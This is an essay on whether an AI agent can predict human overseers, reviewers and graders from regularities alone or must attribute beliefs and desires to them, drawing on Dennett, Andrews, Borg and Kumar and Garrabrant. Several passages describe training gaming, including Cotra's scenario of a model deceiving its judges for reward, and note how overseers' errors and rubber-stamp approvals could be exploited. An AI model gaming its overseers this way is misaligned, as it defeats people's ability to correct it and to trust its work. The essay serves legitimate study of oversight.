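# Can an AI predict human oversight without attributing beliefs and desires to the overseers?

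## What would it mean to predict oversight as part of the environment?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check, approve, correct or penalize what the system does, either themselves or through tools they set up. A person who does the checking is an overseer. Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with access to files, programs and the internet. An agent that chooses its steps by their likely results has to predict its overseers' reactions along with everything else, because those reactions are among the results.

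On one view, predicting oversight is like predicting that a server will be slow on Monday mornings. Overseers react in regular ways, and the system learns the regularities without representing anyone's mind. This is oversight as dynamics, where "dynamics" means the rules by which an environment changes from one moment to the next. On the opposing view, a system that predicts overseers reliably must in effect represent what they know and want. It then takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The collapse claim is that oversight as dynamics, once it predicts reliably, is in fact the intentional stance.

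### What there is to predict

The three events that matter most are an overseer noticing something, approving it and penalizing it. Approval and penalties usually leave public traces, such as a click on "accept", a low score or a round of retraining. Noticing may leave no trace, since a reviewer can notice a fault and say nothing, and the word itself attributes a state of mind to her. Anyone who wants to treat oversight purely as dynamics has to replace noticing with something observable, such as a comment in the margin, a flagged line or a question to a colleague, which may not capture everything that noticing involves.

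Much oversight is now automated at the moment of checking. A grader is a program or model that scores an AI system's output in training or testing. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based graders, which may run tests or look for an exact string, from model-based graders, which use a second AI model to score the work against a written rubric. A monitor is a program or model that checks for misconduct in the system's actions or in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An AI can predict the result of a string match without attributing beliefs or desires to anything. It is less clear whether it can predict a model-based grader's score that way. In both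 cases, people wrote the checks and can change them.

Even when a person makes the decision, it can be very regular. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A predictor that used only the type of request and the number of earlier requests would do rather well here, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

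That is real but limited support for the dynamics view, since many of these users were probably clicking by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. The type of request is a poor guide to which plans a given user will reject, and the dispute is about what else a predictor needs.

The question matters for AI safety largely because of training gaming, in which a model behaves well in training because of how training rewards or changes it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a model called Alex, trained with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex comes to understand how its training works, including the psychology of the people who designed the training. Human judges make systematic errors, so some deceptive acts earn more reward than honest ones, and training pushes Alex toward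 those acts. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

In Cotra's scenario, Alex knows about psychology. But overseers' systematic errors are also regularities, and a system could learn that confident summaries score well without knowing why. Evidence that a system cannot attribute mental states would give some reassurance if training gaming requires that ability, but very little if learning regularities is enough.

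### A reviewer who may have read only the early draft

Suppose an AI agent writes a report and leaves an early draft in a shared folder. The draft has a wrong total in a table. The agent corrects the total and submits the final version. A busy reviewer will now accept or reject the report, but she may have read only the early draft.

The agent can predict the reviewer's decision from the outcomes of her earlier reviews and the folder's log of who opened which file. In the past, when she opened a faulty draft and never opened the corrected version, she mostly rejected the report. The log shows the same pattern today, so the agent predicts a rejection. This is behavior reading, which means predicting from observable conduct and circumstances alone.

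The other way to predict her decision is to reason about what she believes and wants. She read the draft, so she thinks the total is wrong, and she doesn't want a faulty report to go out under her name, so she will reject it. Psychologists and philosophers call this mindreading, which means predicting or explaining conduct by attributing mental states such as knowledge, belief and desire. The belief attributed to her here is false, because the table has been corrected since she read the draft, but she will still act on it.

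Both methods predict rejection, so a run of successful predictions is weak evidence of which method produced them. Their predictions differ when something new happens. Suppose a colleague mentions to the reviewer over lunch that the agent has fixed the total. A mindreader revises the belief it attributes to her and expects her to accept. A behavior reader needs a similar enough earlier case to predict this, and the folder's log doesn't record lunch conversations.

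### What the collapse claim could mean

People who hold that the dynamics view collapses can mean quite different things by it, and evidence against one version may leave another untouched.

Taken as a claim about meaning, it holds that predicting an agent reliably just *is* treating her as a believer. Dennett's account of belief seems to favor this. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay that explains Dennett's chapter "True Believers" to AI safety researchers, quotes him as holding that a true believer is a system whose behavior is "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". On this account, the reviewer is a believer if the strategy works on her, and no further fact inside her head is needed. But it does not follow that everyone who predicts her is using the strategy. Dennett himself imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human society, and therefore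 the reviewer, from its microphysics without ever treating anybody as having beliefs.

The claim about meaning concerns what counts as treating someone as a believer, so no experiment on an AI system could decide it. Arguments and imagined cases do bear on it, and the case of the Martians counts against it. A defender can reply that no AI system resembles the Martians, but that changes the claim into one about what is feasible.

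A claim about content is bolder and easier to test. It holds that any reliable predictor of the reviewer has internal states that encode what she knows and wants, whatever its designers intended. Dennett offers this claim only limited support. In the passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, he considers it beyond serious doubt that talk of beliefs and desires describes a real pattern in behavior, but he leaves open whether a similar pattern inside the brain produces that behavior. He was writing about believers, but the same caution applies to whatever predicts them. A predictor might capture the pattern in the reviewer's behavior without having internal states that correspond one-to-one to her beliefs.

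To test this, researchers would have to find a state inside the predictor that differs according to whether the reviewer has learned of the correction, alter that state directly, and see whether the predicted verdict changes. A positive result may show that the state tracks her knowledge, meaning that it depends, and not by accident, on whether she knows of the correction. It would not by itself show that the state represents her knowledge, which is a stronger condition requiring the state to have the content *that she knows*.

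The most modest version, and arguably the most plausible, is that a predictor without mindreading is possible in principle but no feasible one works. If ten yes-or-no circumstances might bear on the verdict (did she open the final version, did a colleague speak to her, did she get the agent's message, and so on), a bare table of past outcomes needs 1,024 entries, one for each combination. A single variable, whether she thinks the total is still wrong, sums up most of these combinations. More generally, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests in a footnote that it may be hard to keep increasingly intelligent systems from discovering the intentional pattern, because that pattern compresses the data so well, at least until they are capable enough to model people as collections of cells.

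That exception makes the claim one about how much data and computation prediction requires, which varies with the task. For a single reviewer with a fixed checklist, the table may be short. Testing the claim would require measuring, over a stated range of situations, how much data and computation a behavior reader needs to match a mindreader, and whether the gap widens as the situations become more varied.

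### Systems that do not model people

Much AI safety research aims to give AI systems a better grasp of people. *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, even sets the goal of designing AIs that reason about others in terms of beliefs and desires, as humans do. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant instead called for more work on advanced AI that does without models of humans, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

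Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. In their example, an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. If the system has no model of humans, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. If the system does model humans, it may have designed the network to win their approval, and the developers should expect to be fooled wherever a bad network that looks good is easier to design than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares from past test papers instead of the material, so that the higher the score, the less it reveals about the student's knowledge of the subject. They concede that doing without human models only reduces the problem, because developers who reject every design they can see is flawed,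 and then adjust the system, are themselves selecting for flaws they cannot see. They judge this pressure weaker because it acts less often.

They also worry about manipulation. A good psychological model of people can be used to predict their mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook, so a small error in building the system could turn that model into a tool against them.

*Thoughts on Human Models* uses the term "human model" broadly. One of its examples is a highly accurate machine-learning model of whether humans would approve of a described outcome. Such a model could predict behavior without representing beliefs or desires, and the argument about audits would still apply to it. So even if the dynamics view is right and oversight is predictable without mindreading, the danger to audits remains. Two further worries in the post depend on a richer model of people. A detailed simulation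 of a person might itself be able to suffer, and modeling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though the post considers this second possibility a small addition to the risk.

Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes a compromise called a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but can model people only in a restricted way. The entry compares it to a follower of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who explained behavior without appealing to inner mental detail. Among the early proposals, this is about as close as any comes to deliberately designing an AI that predicts oversight as part of the environment's dynamics.

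Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, under the heading "implicit human models", that such a restriction may be hard to maintain. A transit network is for human passengers, so the task already contains information about people. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (2021), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considered hiding what humans are like from a model to keep it from learning to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. But human artifacts in the environment would reveal some of this information, and training the model to answer people's questions may provide enough to infer how those people conceive of the world. Christiano concluded that hiding the information is probably not a good solution, since it depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly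 capable learner.

Garrabrant discussed oversight in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021. Shah first argued that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task and hardly at all on where its feedback comes from, so a system trained to do physics need not learn much about people. Garrabrant answered that some training methods ask people to oversee how the system reaches its answers, whatever the subject, and that this oversight brings in much of what is distinctive about human beings. Shah agreed and distinguished feedback on results from feedback on process. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans, since a prediction in physics is right or wrong, but feedback on process can't be, because there seems to be no neat, human-independent standard for judging how someone reasons. Shah guessed, with an admittedly invented figure, that process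 feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, while adding perhaps one percent in a system for sales or marketing.

They still disagreed about how much this matters. Garrabrant thought researchers might one day learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but had little hope that they could distinguish acceptable thinking about people from plans to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and doubted that building systems that hardly model humans would be a workable route to safety.

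The exchange makes it plausible that training by human oversight puts information about the overseers into a system. It gives weaker support to the collapse claim, because information about people can take many forms. For example, a physics system might retain only the fact that reviewers mark down proofs with skipped steps. This fact helps predict the reviewers' behavior without attributing beliefs or desires to them.

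## What are Dennett's three stances, and how would each predict an overseer?

Daniel Dennett's three stances, the physical, the design and the intentional, are strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Each consists of assumptions about the thing and a method for predicting from them. A predictor can take any of the stances toward the same object, but they differ in how much the predictor has to know and in what makes the prediction fail.

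### A chess computer and its opponent

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained the stances through a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. An opponent who knows the program can take the design stance, following the program's instructions to work out the computer's reply to any move. A predictor taking this stance divides a thing into parts with functions and assumes that each part performs its function. The parts can be as large as a component that generates strategies or as small as a transistor, and the predictor need not know what they are made of. The prediction comes true as long as nothing breaks down.

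From the physical stance, the opponent would ignore functions and apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the input energy until a reply comes out. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a "pointless and herculean labor". In practice, people mostly take the physical stance toward things that have broken, such as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. Someone taking the design stance can't predict a breakdown, because they assume there won't be one.

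By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent could still predict a move by taking the intentional stance, which means working out which move is most rational given the goals and rules of chess and the machine's information about the game. This relies on the machine working as designed and on the design being good enough to find the best move, so a weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong even when every part is working.

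Dennett considered it a small step from attributing "information" and "goals" to a system to attributing "beliefs" and "desires", because the calculation is the same whichever words we use. But the system must be able to use the information. A sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a weak sense, which doesn't help anyone predict what he will do.

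Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described the intentional strategy step by step. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, works out on the same grounds what it ought to want, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Much depends on the word "ought", and Dennett gives rules for applying it:

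- Attribute to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. This attributes slightly too much, because people forget things.
- Attribute a false belief only with a story about how the agent came by it, and expect that story to consist mainly of true beliefs. Someone falsely believes what Jones told him because he truly believes that Jones said it and that Jones is clever.
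- Attribute the basic desires that any such agent ought to have, such as survival and comfort for a person, and then desires for whatever it believes to be the best means to them.
- Start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires.

### Three predictions about one reviewer

An AI agent could use each stance to predict the verdict of the reviewer who may have read only the early draft with the wrong total. From the physical stance, it would have to calculate her verdict from the physical state of her body, her office and everything that will reach her before she decides, including the sound waves of a colleague's remark at lunch. Nobody can do that calculation, but cruder physical predictions are still useful. For example, if the building loses power, the agent can predict that she won't give a verdict this afternoon, whatever she thinks of the table.

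From the design stance, the agent would treat the review as a procedure in which the reviewer is one working part. Suppose the company instructs reviewers to open the submitted version, check the totals and reject the report if one is wrong. The submitted total is right, so the agent predicts acceptance. If the reviewer has read only the draft, that prediction will probably be wrong, because one part of the procedure did not work as designed. The agent could switch to a more realistic description, in which reviewers judge whichever version they happened to open. It would then predict rejection from the folder's log, but it could not use the remark at lunch, because the description does not cover such evidence.

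From the intentional stance, the agent uses the overseer's beliefs and desires to predict that she will reject the report, and Dennett's rules explain where her belief comes from. The wrong total matters to her work and she has seen it, so she knows that the draft contained it. The corrected file is in the folder, but she hasn't opened it, so like the sheik's encyclopedia it doesn't yet affect what she does. Her false belief about the report comes from true ones, as Dennett requires, since she did read a file with that title and its total was wrong. Once a colleague has told her of the correction over lunch, it is rational for her to accept the report, or at least to open the file again.

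That last prediction leaves two options open, which is typical of the intentional strategy. In most chess positions, many moves are legal but only a few make sense, and the strategy narrows the choice to those few. It is much worse at predicting fine detail. Dennett notes that it can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may let us predict very confidently which side the politician will take.

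The strategy fails when people do not act sensibly on what is in front of them. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, for example, most testers let a clearly dangerous command through. Anyone who assumed that the testers had read the command and wanted to avoid harm would have predicted refusal nearly every time. Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, people revise what they think the other person knew before they doubt that the person is rational. Here they would conclude that most testers can't have read the request. That may well be true, but they would reach that conclusion only after seeing the result, whereas the number of earlier requests could have been used to predict it beforehand.

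When a person remains unpredictable from the intentional stance, Dennett says a predictor with enough evidence about that person's patterns of response can fall back on "a species of design stance". His example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

This retreat is the closest that the three stances come to oversight as dynamics, but the fit is loose. Predicting the reviewer from a table of her past verdicts doesn't involve applying the laws of physics, or assuming that she performs a function properly or is rational. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, report that the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan found the design stance ambiguous here. A design-stance prediction might start from what a thing is actually disposed to do, or from what its design is supposed to make it do. Learned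 regularities qualify only if actual dispositions are enough, and Millikan chose the stricter definition, which requires starting from what the design is supposed to do. Under that definition, oversight as dynamics falls outside all three stances, so the fact that an AI system isn't doing physics wouldn't show that it is taking the intentional stance toward its overseers.

### Mrs. Gardner's telephone call

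The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians who predict human society from its microphysics. They can work out, days ahead, the ink marks that will report the closing stock prices. If they can do this without attributing beliefs, people would seem to be believers only from the viewpoint of observers who are not clever enough to predict them any other way.

In reply, Dennett imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets the caller affectionately, repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

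The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate the whole journey, including how the car avoids a collision by slowing at an intersection five miles from the house. The Earthling's prediction looks like magic to him because he can't see how the Earthling could know that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

Dennett concludes that a Martian who sees only particles misses a real, objective pattern. The Martian can predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker telephoning an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but doesn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The reviewer's belief about the total is part of such a pattern, because it connects the many ways she could learn of the correction with the many ways she could respond, such as clicking a button or writing an email.

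The argument shows that the pattern exists, but not that a predictor must use it, because the Martian in the story predicts as well as the Earthling. The Martian just doesn't group together the cases that lead to the same result. He might discover the pattern by calculating what each alternative movement of the broker's fingers would have led to and seeing that the results agree, but he would already have made all his predictions without it.

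The contest better supports the modest version of the collapse claim, which says that prediction without mindreading is possible in principle but not feasible. The Earthling needed to hear only one side of a telephone call, while the Martian needed information about the traffic for miles around. Any real AI system has limited data and computing power, and in that respect is much more like the Earthling.

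Dennett leaves out a third possible contestant, someone who has overheard hundreds of calls in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen and written down what arrived in the drive after each one. She uses no physics and has no opinion about what anybody wants. On an ordinary evening she would match the Earthling with very little effort. But if Mrs. Gardner adds that the usual wine shop has burned down, the Earthling still expects a bottle, perhaps from another shop and a few minutes late, while the record keeper may have no similar evening to go by. The contest shows how much easier it is to predict people from beliefs and desires than from particles, but it does not measure the advantage over good records, which is the comparison that matters for oversight as dynamics.

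Dennett points out a flaw in the story. The Martian is betting against the Earthling, and so already treats one human being as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett takes this to show that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves, or toward their fellows if they want to learn what those fellows know. An AI agent is arguably in this position if it asks the reviewer which version she read and relies on her answer, but it is not if it only consults the log.

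Even so, Dennett grants that the Martians might fail to recognize human beings as intentional systems, but he thinks they could not lack the concepts of belief and desire. If the argument carries over to a highly intelligent AI, the system could take the intentional stance toward its overseers, but it might not.

### Where the design stance ends

The design stance and the intentional stance are less clearly separate than the chess example suggests. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett allows that we may count the intentional stance as a special case of the design stance, one that treats the designed thing as a kind of agent. His later chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) also calls it a "subspecies" of the design stance. This fits his 1971 account, in which the computer's opponent assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal.

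The extra assumption can be very useful. Dennett points out that when a chess computer has only one move that avoids disaster, its opponent can predict that move with great confidence while knowing nothing about the program, because any competent player would make the same move, whatever the player was built from.

If the intentional stance is a kind of design stance, then evidence that an AI system predicts its overseers from the design stance doesn't settle whether it attributes beliefs and desires to them. The system might also be assuming that overseers act rationally on what they believe. But many design-stance predictions make no such assumption, as when someone sets an alarm clock and expects it to ring.

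Vermaas and colleagues find that Dennett uses "design stance" for two different things. He often argues that a designer's intentions are irrelevant to what a thing is for, since a person can use an old iron as a doorstop. Yet he also describes reverse engineering, or working out a device's design from the finished device, as reconstructing the reasons its engineers had. Vermaas and colleagues propose keeping both ideas and giving them separate names.

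In the teleological design stance, the predictor assigns a purpose to a thing and functions to its parts, and considers how the parts would best serve that purpose, without considering anyone else's intentions. For example, investigators who find that a spark from a switch set off a gas explosion may say that the switch functioned as a detonator without supposing that anyone designed it as one. In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes that another agent gave the thing its purpose and functions, and makes the prediction partly by treating that agent as rational, with goals and beliefs.

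The two can give different answers. Vermaas and colleagues discuss Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper, which would work as simple batteries. Someone who considers only what the vessels are good for may conclude that they supplied electricity. A rival hypothesis is that the vessels held sacred scrolls, and that their makers chose iron and copper because they believed the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. Only someone who considers the makers' beliefs would reach that hypothesis.

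Now suppose an AI agent has never seen the company's review procedure and knows only its purpose, which is to keep wrong figures from reaching customers. From the teleological design stance, the agent works out how a review would best achieve this. Such a review would check the version that customers will receive, and that version is correct, so the agent predicts acceptance. The agent treats the reviewer as a part with a function and attributes no beliefs to anyone.

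We may be able to understand some processes by attributing a purpose to them without any beliefs. Von Bülow (2014) argues in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that evolution is one of them. Dennett describes natural selection as the work of "Mother Nature", but attributing beliefs to her adds nothing, because she just does what she "desires" to do. Similarly, it may help to think of a review process as aiming at correct figures, and attributing beliefs becomes useful only if someone involved can be misinformed.

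Suppose the manager who wrote the procedure believed that files in the shared folder never change once a review has begun, so she told reviewers to work from the first version they receive. An agent that predicts from the purpose alone still expects the process to accept a corrected report. An agent that takes the intentional designer stance, and correctly attributes this false belief to the manager, expects the process to reject it. The second prediction depends on the manager's belief, but the agent need not attribute any belief about the total to the reviewer, who is only following instructions.

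That result only partly supports the collapse claim, which is about overseers. A manager who writes the rules but never looks at a report isn't an overseer. Sometimes the same people do both, as when developers write a grader and also read the outputs it has scored. Predicting the grader from its designers' beliefs would then involve taking the intentional stance toward overseers.

The agent may also not need to think about the manager for long. After a few rejections, it can assign the process a different function, checking the first version received, and make the same predictions from the teleological design stance. Vermaas and colleagues consider this stance more efficient whenever it predicts equally well. When it fails, they suggest turning to the designer if a different set of functions would make sense given what the designer knew. Attributing beliefs to the manager might therefore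 only be a way to find a rule that the agent can later use without considering those beliefs.

Some philosophers doubt that the teleological design stance is free of intentions. Vermaas and colleagues report that Jerry Fodor and Matthew Ratcliffe argued that the concept of design presupposes a designer. Vermaas and colleagues reply that this is true of the intentional designer stance but need not be true of the teleological one.

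They concede that their distinction doesn't answer an argument by Lynne Rudder Baker. Baker holds that an artifact malfunctions only in relation to what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of organisms, "the design level tends to collapse into the intentional". If malfunction is instead independent of anyone's intentions, the design level tends to collapse into the physical.

Baker's argument concerns what makes something a malfunction, which a predictor often doesn't need to know. Perhaps a review process counts as malfunctioning only because people intended it to do something else. An AI agent could still learn from a list of past errors which outcomes count as failures, and predict the next one, without representing what anyone intended.

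### Using a stance and being describable as using it

Dennett holds that anyone is free not to take the intentional stance toward the reviewer, but whether it would succeed in predicting her is an objective matter. Its success would make her someone who has beliefs, but it wouldn't show how the AI agent actually predicts her.

The same distinction applies when someone tries to predict the agent. Suppose an engineer notices that the agent leaves the reviewer a note about the corrected total whenever, according to the log, she has opened only the draft. The engineer can predict the next note by supposing that the agent believes that the reviewer believes the total is wrong. The agent can then be described as taking the intentional stance toward the reviewer. But it may contain only a learned rule that notes raise the rate of acceptance when a reviewer has opened a draft and not the final version.

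Dennett's view gives the collapse claim some support. For Dennett, a system has a belief if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief, and there is nothing more to having one. So if the most predictive interpretation of the agent includes beliefs about what the reviewer believes, the agent really has those beliefs, whatever its internal workings. But there is a competing interpretation, since an engineer could predict the same notes by supposing that the agent only keeps track of opened files. The two interpretations make the same predictions until the agent receives a new kind of information, such as a message that a colleague has told the reviewer about the correction. When attributing beliefs does more than redescribe a simple rule is a large, separate question.

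Whether the agent uses the intentional stance depends on how it reaches its predictions, not on what its variables are called. Dennett himself allowed "information" and "goals" to stand in for beliefs and desires. An agent's developers might label its internal variables "document status" and "rejection tendency" and sincerely deny that it attributes beliefs to anyone. It would still be using the intentional stance if it worked out what would be reasonable for the reviewer to do given her goals and her information, whether or not that information is correct.

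That calculation takes the reviewer's information and goals as separate inputs. Suppose the agent learns that her manager has told her to approve everything that arrives before Friday's deadline. An agent that uses the intentional stance can keep the belief about the total that it attributes to her, change the goal it attributes to her, and predict that she will approve a report she thinks is faulty. The learned rule about drafts and notes has no separate entry for her goals, so an agent that relies on it would probably first have to see how she decides on a few such Fridays.

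## Can overseers be predicted from their roles and procedures alone?

The best case for oversight as dynamics starts with the idea that people may attribute beliefs and desires to one another much less often than philosophers have assumed. If a customer can predict what a bank teller will do without thinking about the teller's mind, perhaps an AI agent can predict a reviewer in the same way.

### Routines, roles and promises

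Philosophers call everyday mindreading "folk psychology". In *The Domain of Folk Psychology*, José Luis Bermúdez (2003) notes that they are unusually unanimous in crediting it with our success in dealing with one another, though he thinks it plays a smaller part. Eickers (2023), in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, reports Bermúdez's view that in highly structured, repeatable situations people rely on scripts and attribute no mental states. A script is a stored description of how a familiar kind of event goes, including who does what and in which order. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed the idea in the 1970s for research on artificial intelligence, with a restaurant as their standard case. In Eickers's bakery example, a customer needs no theory of the baker's desires to expect that the baker, unlike a stranger in the street, will hand over a loaf on request.

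In the textbook *Philosophy of Psychology* (2005), Bermúdez argues that folk psychology is too slow for most social life, which consists largely of almost instant adjustments to other people. Using it means working out what another person believes and wants, choosing the principles that apply and deducing what follows. Fictional detectives reason this way when they explain a case, but it seems an odd model for ordinary dealings.

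The difficulty grows when you have to coordinate with several people, say A, B and C. What B will do depends on what B expects A and C to do, which depends on what they expect of everyone else, including B. You soon have to keep track of beliefs about beliefs about beliefs for each person. Bermúdez concedes that this is possible in principle, since game theory models people this way, but he thinks people probably don't do it in the vast majority of situations.

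Bermúdez adds an admittedly very rough argument from evolution. Early humans seem to have hunted together and taught one another toolmaking before they had language. If thinking about thoughts requires language, they did this without folk psychology, and people may still rely on those older skills for much of their social interaction.

Only part of this applies to AI. The argument from speed is much weaker, because an agent waiting for a review may have time for thousands of steps of reasoning about one reviewer. The regress is harder to avoid. If a reviewer's verdict depends on what she thinks her manager expects, and the manager's expectations depend on what customers expect of both, even a fast system has reason to rely instead on a record of how such reviews usually turn out.

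Kristin Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, uses everyday examples to argue that people can be predicted from their roles and past behavior. A customer who fills out a withdrawal slip for $100 expects the teller to hand over the money, just as she expects a cash machine to, because both have nearly always paid in the past and paying is their function. Andrews takes a similar view of Mrs. Gardner's telephone call, in which her husband promises to bring home a bottle of wine, and which Dennett used to show the power of the intentional stance. People usually do what they say they will do, and this promise is easy to keep. Adding that the husband believes he should keep it, and wants to, makes the prediction no more accurate.

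Knowing someone's beliefs and desires is sometimes not enough to predict what they will choose. Suppose Curt wants an ice cream and likes ten of the fifteen flavors on offer. An observer who knows only this can rule out five flavors, but one who knows that Curt orders pistachio 80 percent of the time can make a decent guess.

Drawing on social psychology, Andrews says people instead predict from the situation, what they themselves would do, stereotypes, personality traits and a person's past conduct, often combining several. In a 1974 experiment by Walter Mischel and colleagues, participants had to predict how many hours a student named Paul would train for next week's track meet. They could first see either his training hours for last week's meet or his best friend's estimate of how hardworking he was, and significantly more chose the hours.

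It is also unclear whether mindreading predicts better. Timothy Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur asked college students whether they would act in a friendly way toward another student. Those who first considered their reasons for acting were more confident in their predictions but less accurate. Andrews infers that people who look for other people's reasons in order to predict them will also tend to settle on the first plausible ones. That is possible, but the students were predicting their own behavior, so the study is only indirect evidence about predicting others.

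Even predicting someone who has a false belief doesn't always require mindreading. In a standard test for children, a character leaves chocolate in one place and someone moves it while he is away. A child can predict where he will look by attributing a false belief to him, but Andrews points out that the child could also rely on the generalization that people look for things where they left them. An AI could likewise rely on the rule that reviewers judge whichever version they opened.

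Andrews thinks people plausibly predict that a waiter will bring their coffee without mindreading, but plausibly use it to predict an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. She thinks they need it most in anomalous situations, where they have no past experience to generalize from or where someone has behaved strangely. They must then explain what happened, often by attributing beliefs and desires, before they can predict what comes next.

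### What the behavioral rules take for granted

Emma Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, replies that behavior reading among people depends on mindreading. Suppose someone who hasn't eaten for hours leaves the food in front of her untouched. An observer could take this as evidence against the rule that hungry people eat available food, or for the rule that people leave food they dislike. To learn from the case, the observer has to decide whether she likes the food. Similarly, if someone ate ice cream only to be polite, seeing him eat it is poor evidence that he will eat it next time.

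Language raises the same problem, because nobody can apply the rule that people do what they say without knowing what they have said. Borg imagines someone who passes a bakery and says, "Can we stop? I'm hungry." She probably wants to buy something there but hasn't said so, and on most accounts of communication her companion works it out by considering what she meant to convey. Andrews had earlier described a small child who expects a chase when her father says "I'm going to chase you!", even though she is too young to attribute beliefs. The two examples are compatible, since a plain announcement takes less interpretation than a hint. Reviewers' comments include both plain announcements and hints.

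Borg and Andrews also disagree about traits. Borg describes predicting whether Jill will raise her hand in a maths class. Girls in mixed classes do so less often than boys, but someone who knows that Jill is good at maths and that she cares about how few women work in science will expect her to raise her hand, even without having seen her in class. Borg thinks that knowing Jill's character in this way means knowing her mind, and that without this knowledge the observer couldn't tell which of her past actions are relevant. Andrews thinks a trait can be just a label for a class of behaviors. As evidence, she cites a therapy in which autistic children who have difficulty attributing mental states learn to label a smiling person "happy" and to expect laughing and hugging.

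The therapy shows that someone can use a category without mindreading, but not that someone could invent it that way, because the therapists chose the labels and they can attribute mental states. An AI agent may be in the same position as the children. If its log has a column recording whether the reviewer opened the final version, the people who designed the log probably included it because they knew that what a reviewer has read affects what she thinks. The agent can use the column without knowing this. In that case, Borg is right about where the rule came from, but the designers did the mindreading. Her argument applies more strongly to an agent that has to choose its own categories from thousands of recorded details.

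Borg allows that some predictions may involve no fresh attribution of beliefs. A tennis player, for example, may predict a serve from movements too subtle for her to notice consciously. But Borg says those cues help her because she takes her opponent to be playing tennis and not trying to hit her with the ball. Borg also denies that mindreading is slow, since we can sometimes tell from one grimace that someone dislikes beetroot. If Borg is right, Bermúdez's argument from speed is weak even when applied to people, though the regress remains.

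Roles may carry information about minds. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger had people read short passages about everyday roles at their own pace. Mentioning a role, such as "mechanic", led readers to expect certain actions and knowledge. Similarly, hearing that the reviewer is an accountant suggests both that she will check the totals and that she knows how to. Eickers allows scripts to include states such as anger, so the script for buying bread can combine with one for an angry customer who complains about the wait. A predictor that uses such roles and scripts does not clearly avoid attributing mental states. Oversight as dynamics needs roles that only list what their holders do and when.

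### The bad man and the traffic signal

Overseers are in some ways more like officials than bakers, because they apply stated rules and impose consequences. Legal theorists have long debated how much of the law consists of predictions about what officials will do.

In his lecture *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man does. The bad man cares only about the material consequences of his acts, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

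Holmes defines the bad man by what he cares about and leaves open how the bad man predicts what courts will do. The bad man ignores his own conscience, but he would study a judge's opinions, temper and ambitions if that improved his predictions. A model that games its training has similar motives, and it too might or might not attribute beliefs to its overseers.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a figure closer to the dynamics view, an external observer who watches a group and records only regularities in its behavior, including the reproofs and punishments that follow deviations. After a while, the observer can estimate with fair success how likely a given deviation is to be punished. Hart compares him to someone who has watched a traffic signal for a while and will say only that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. That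 person treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain.

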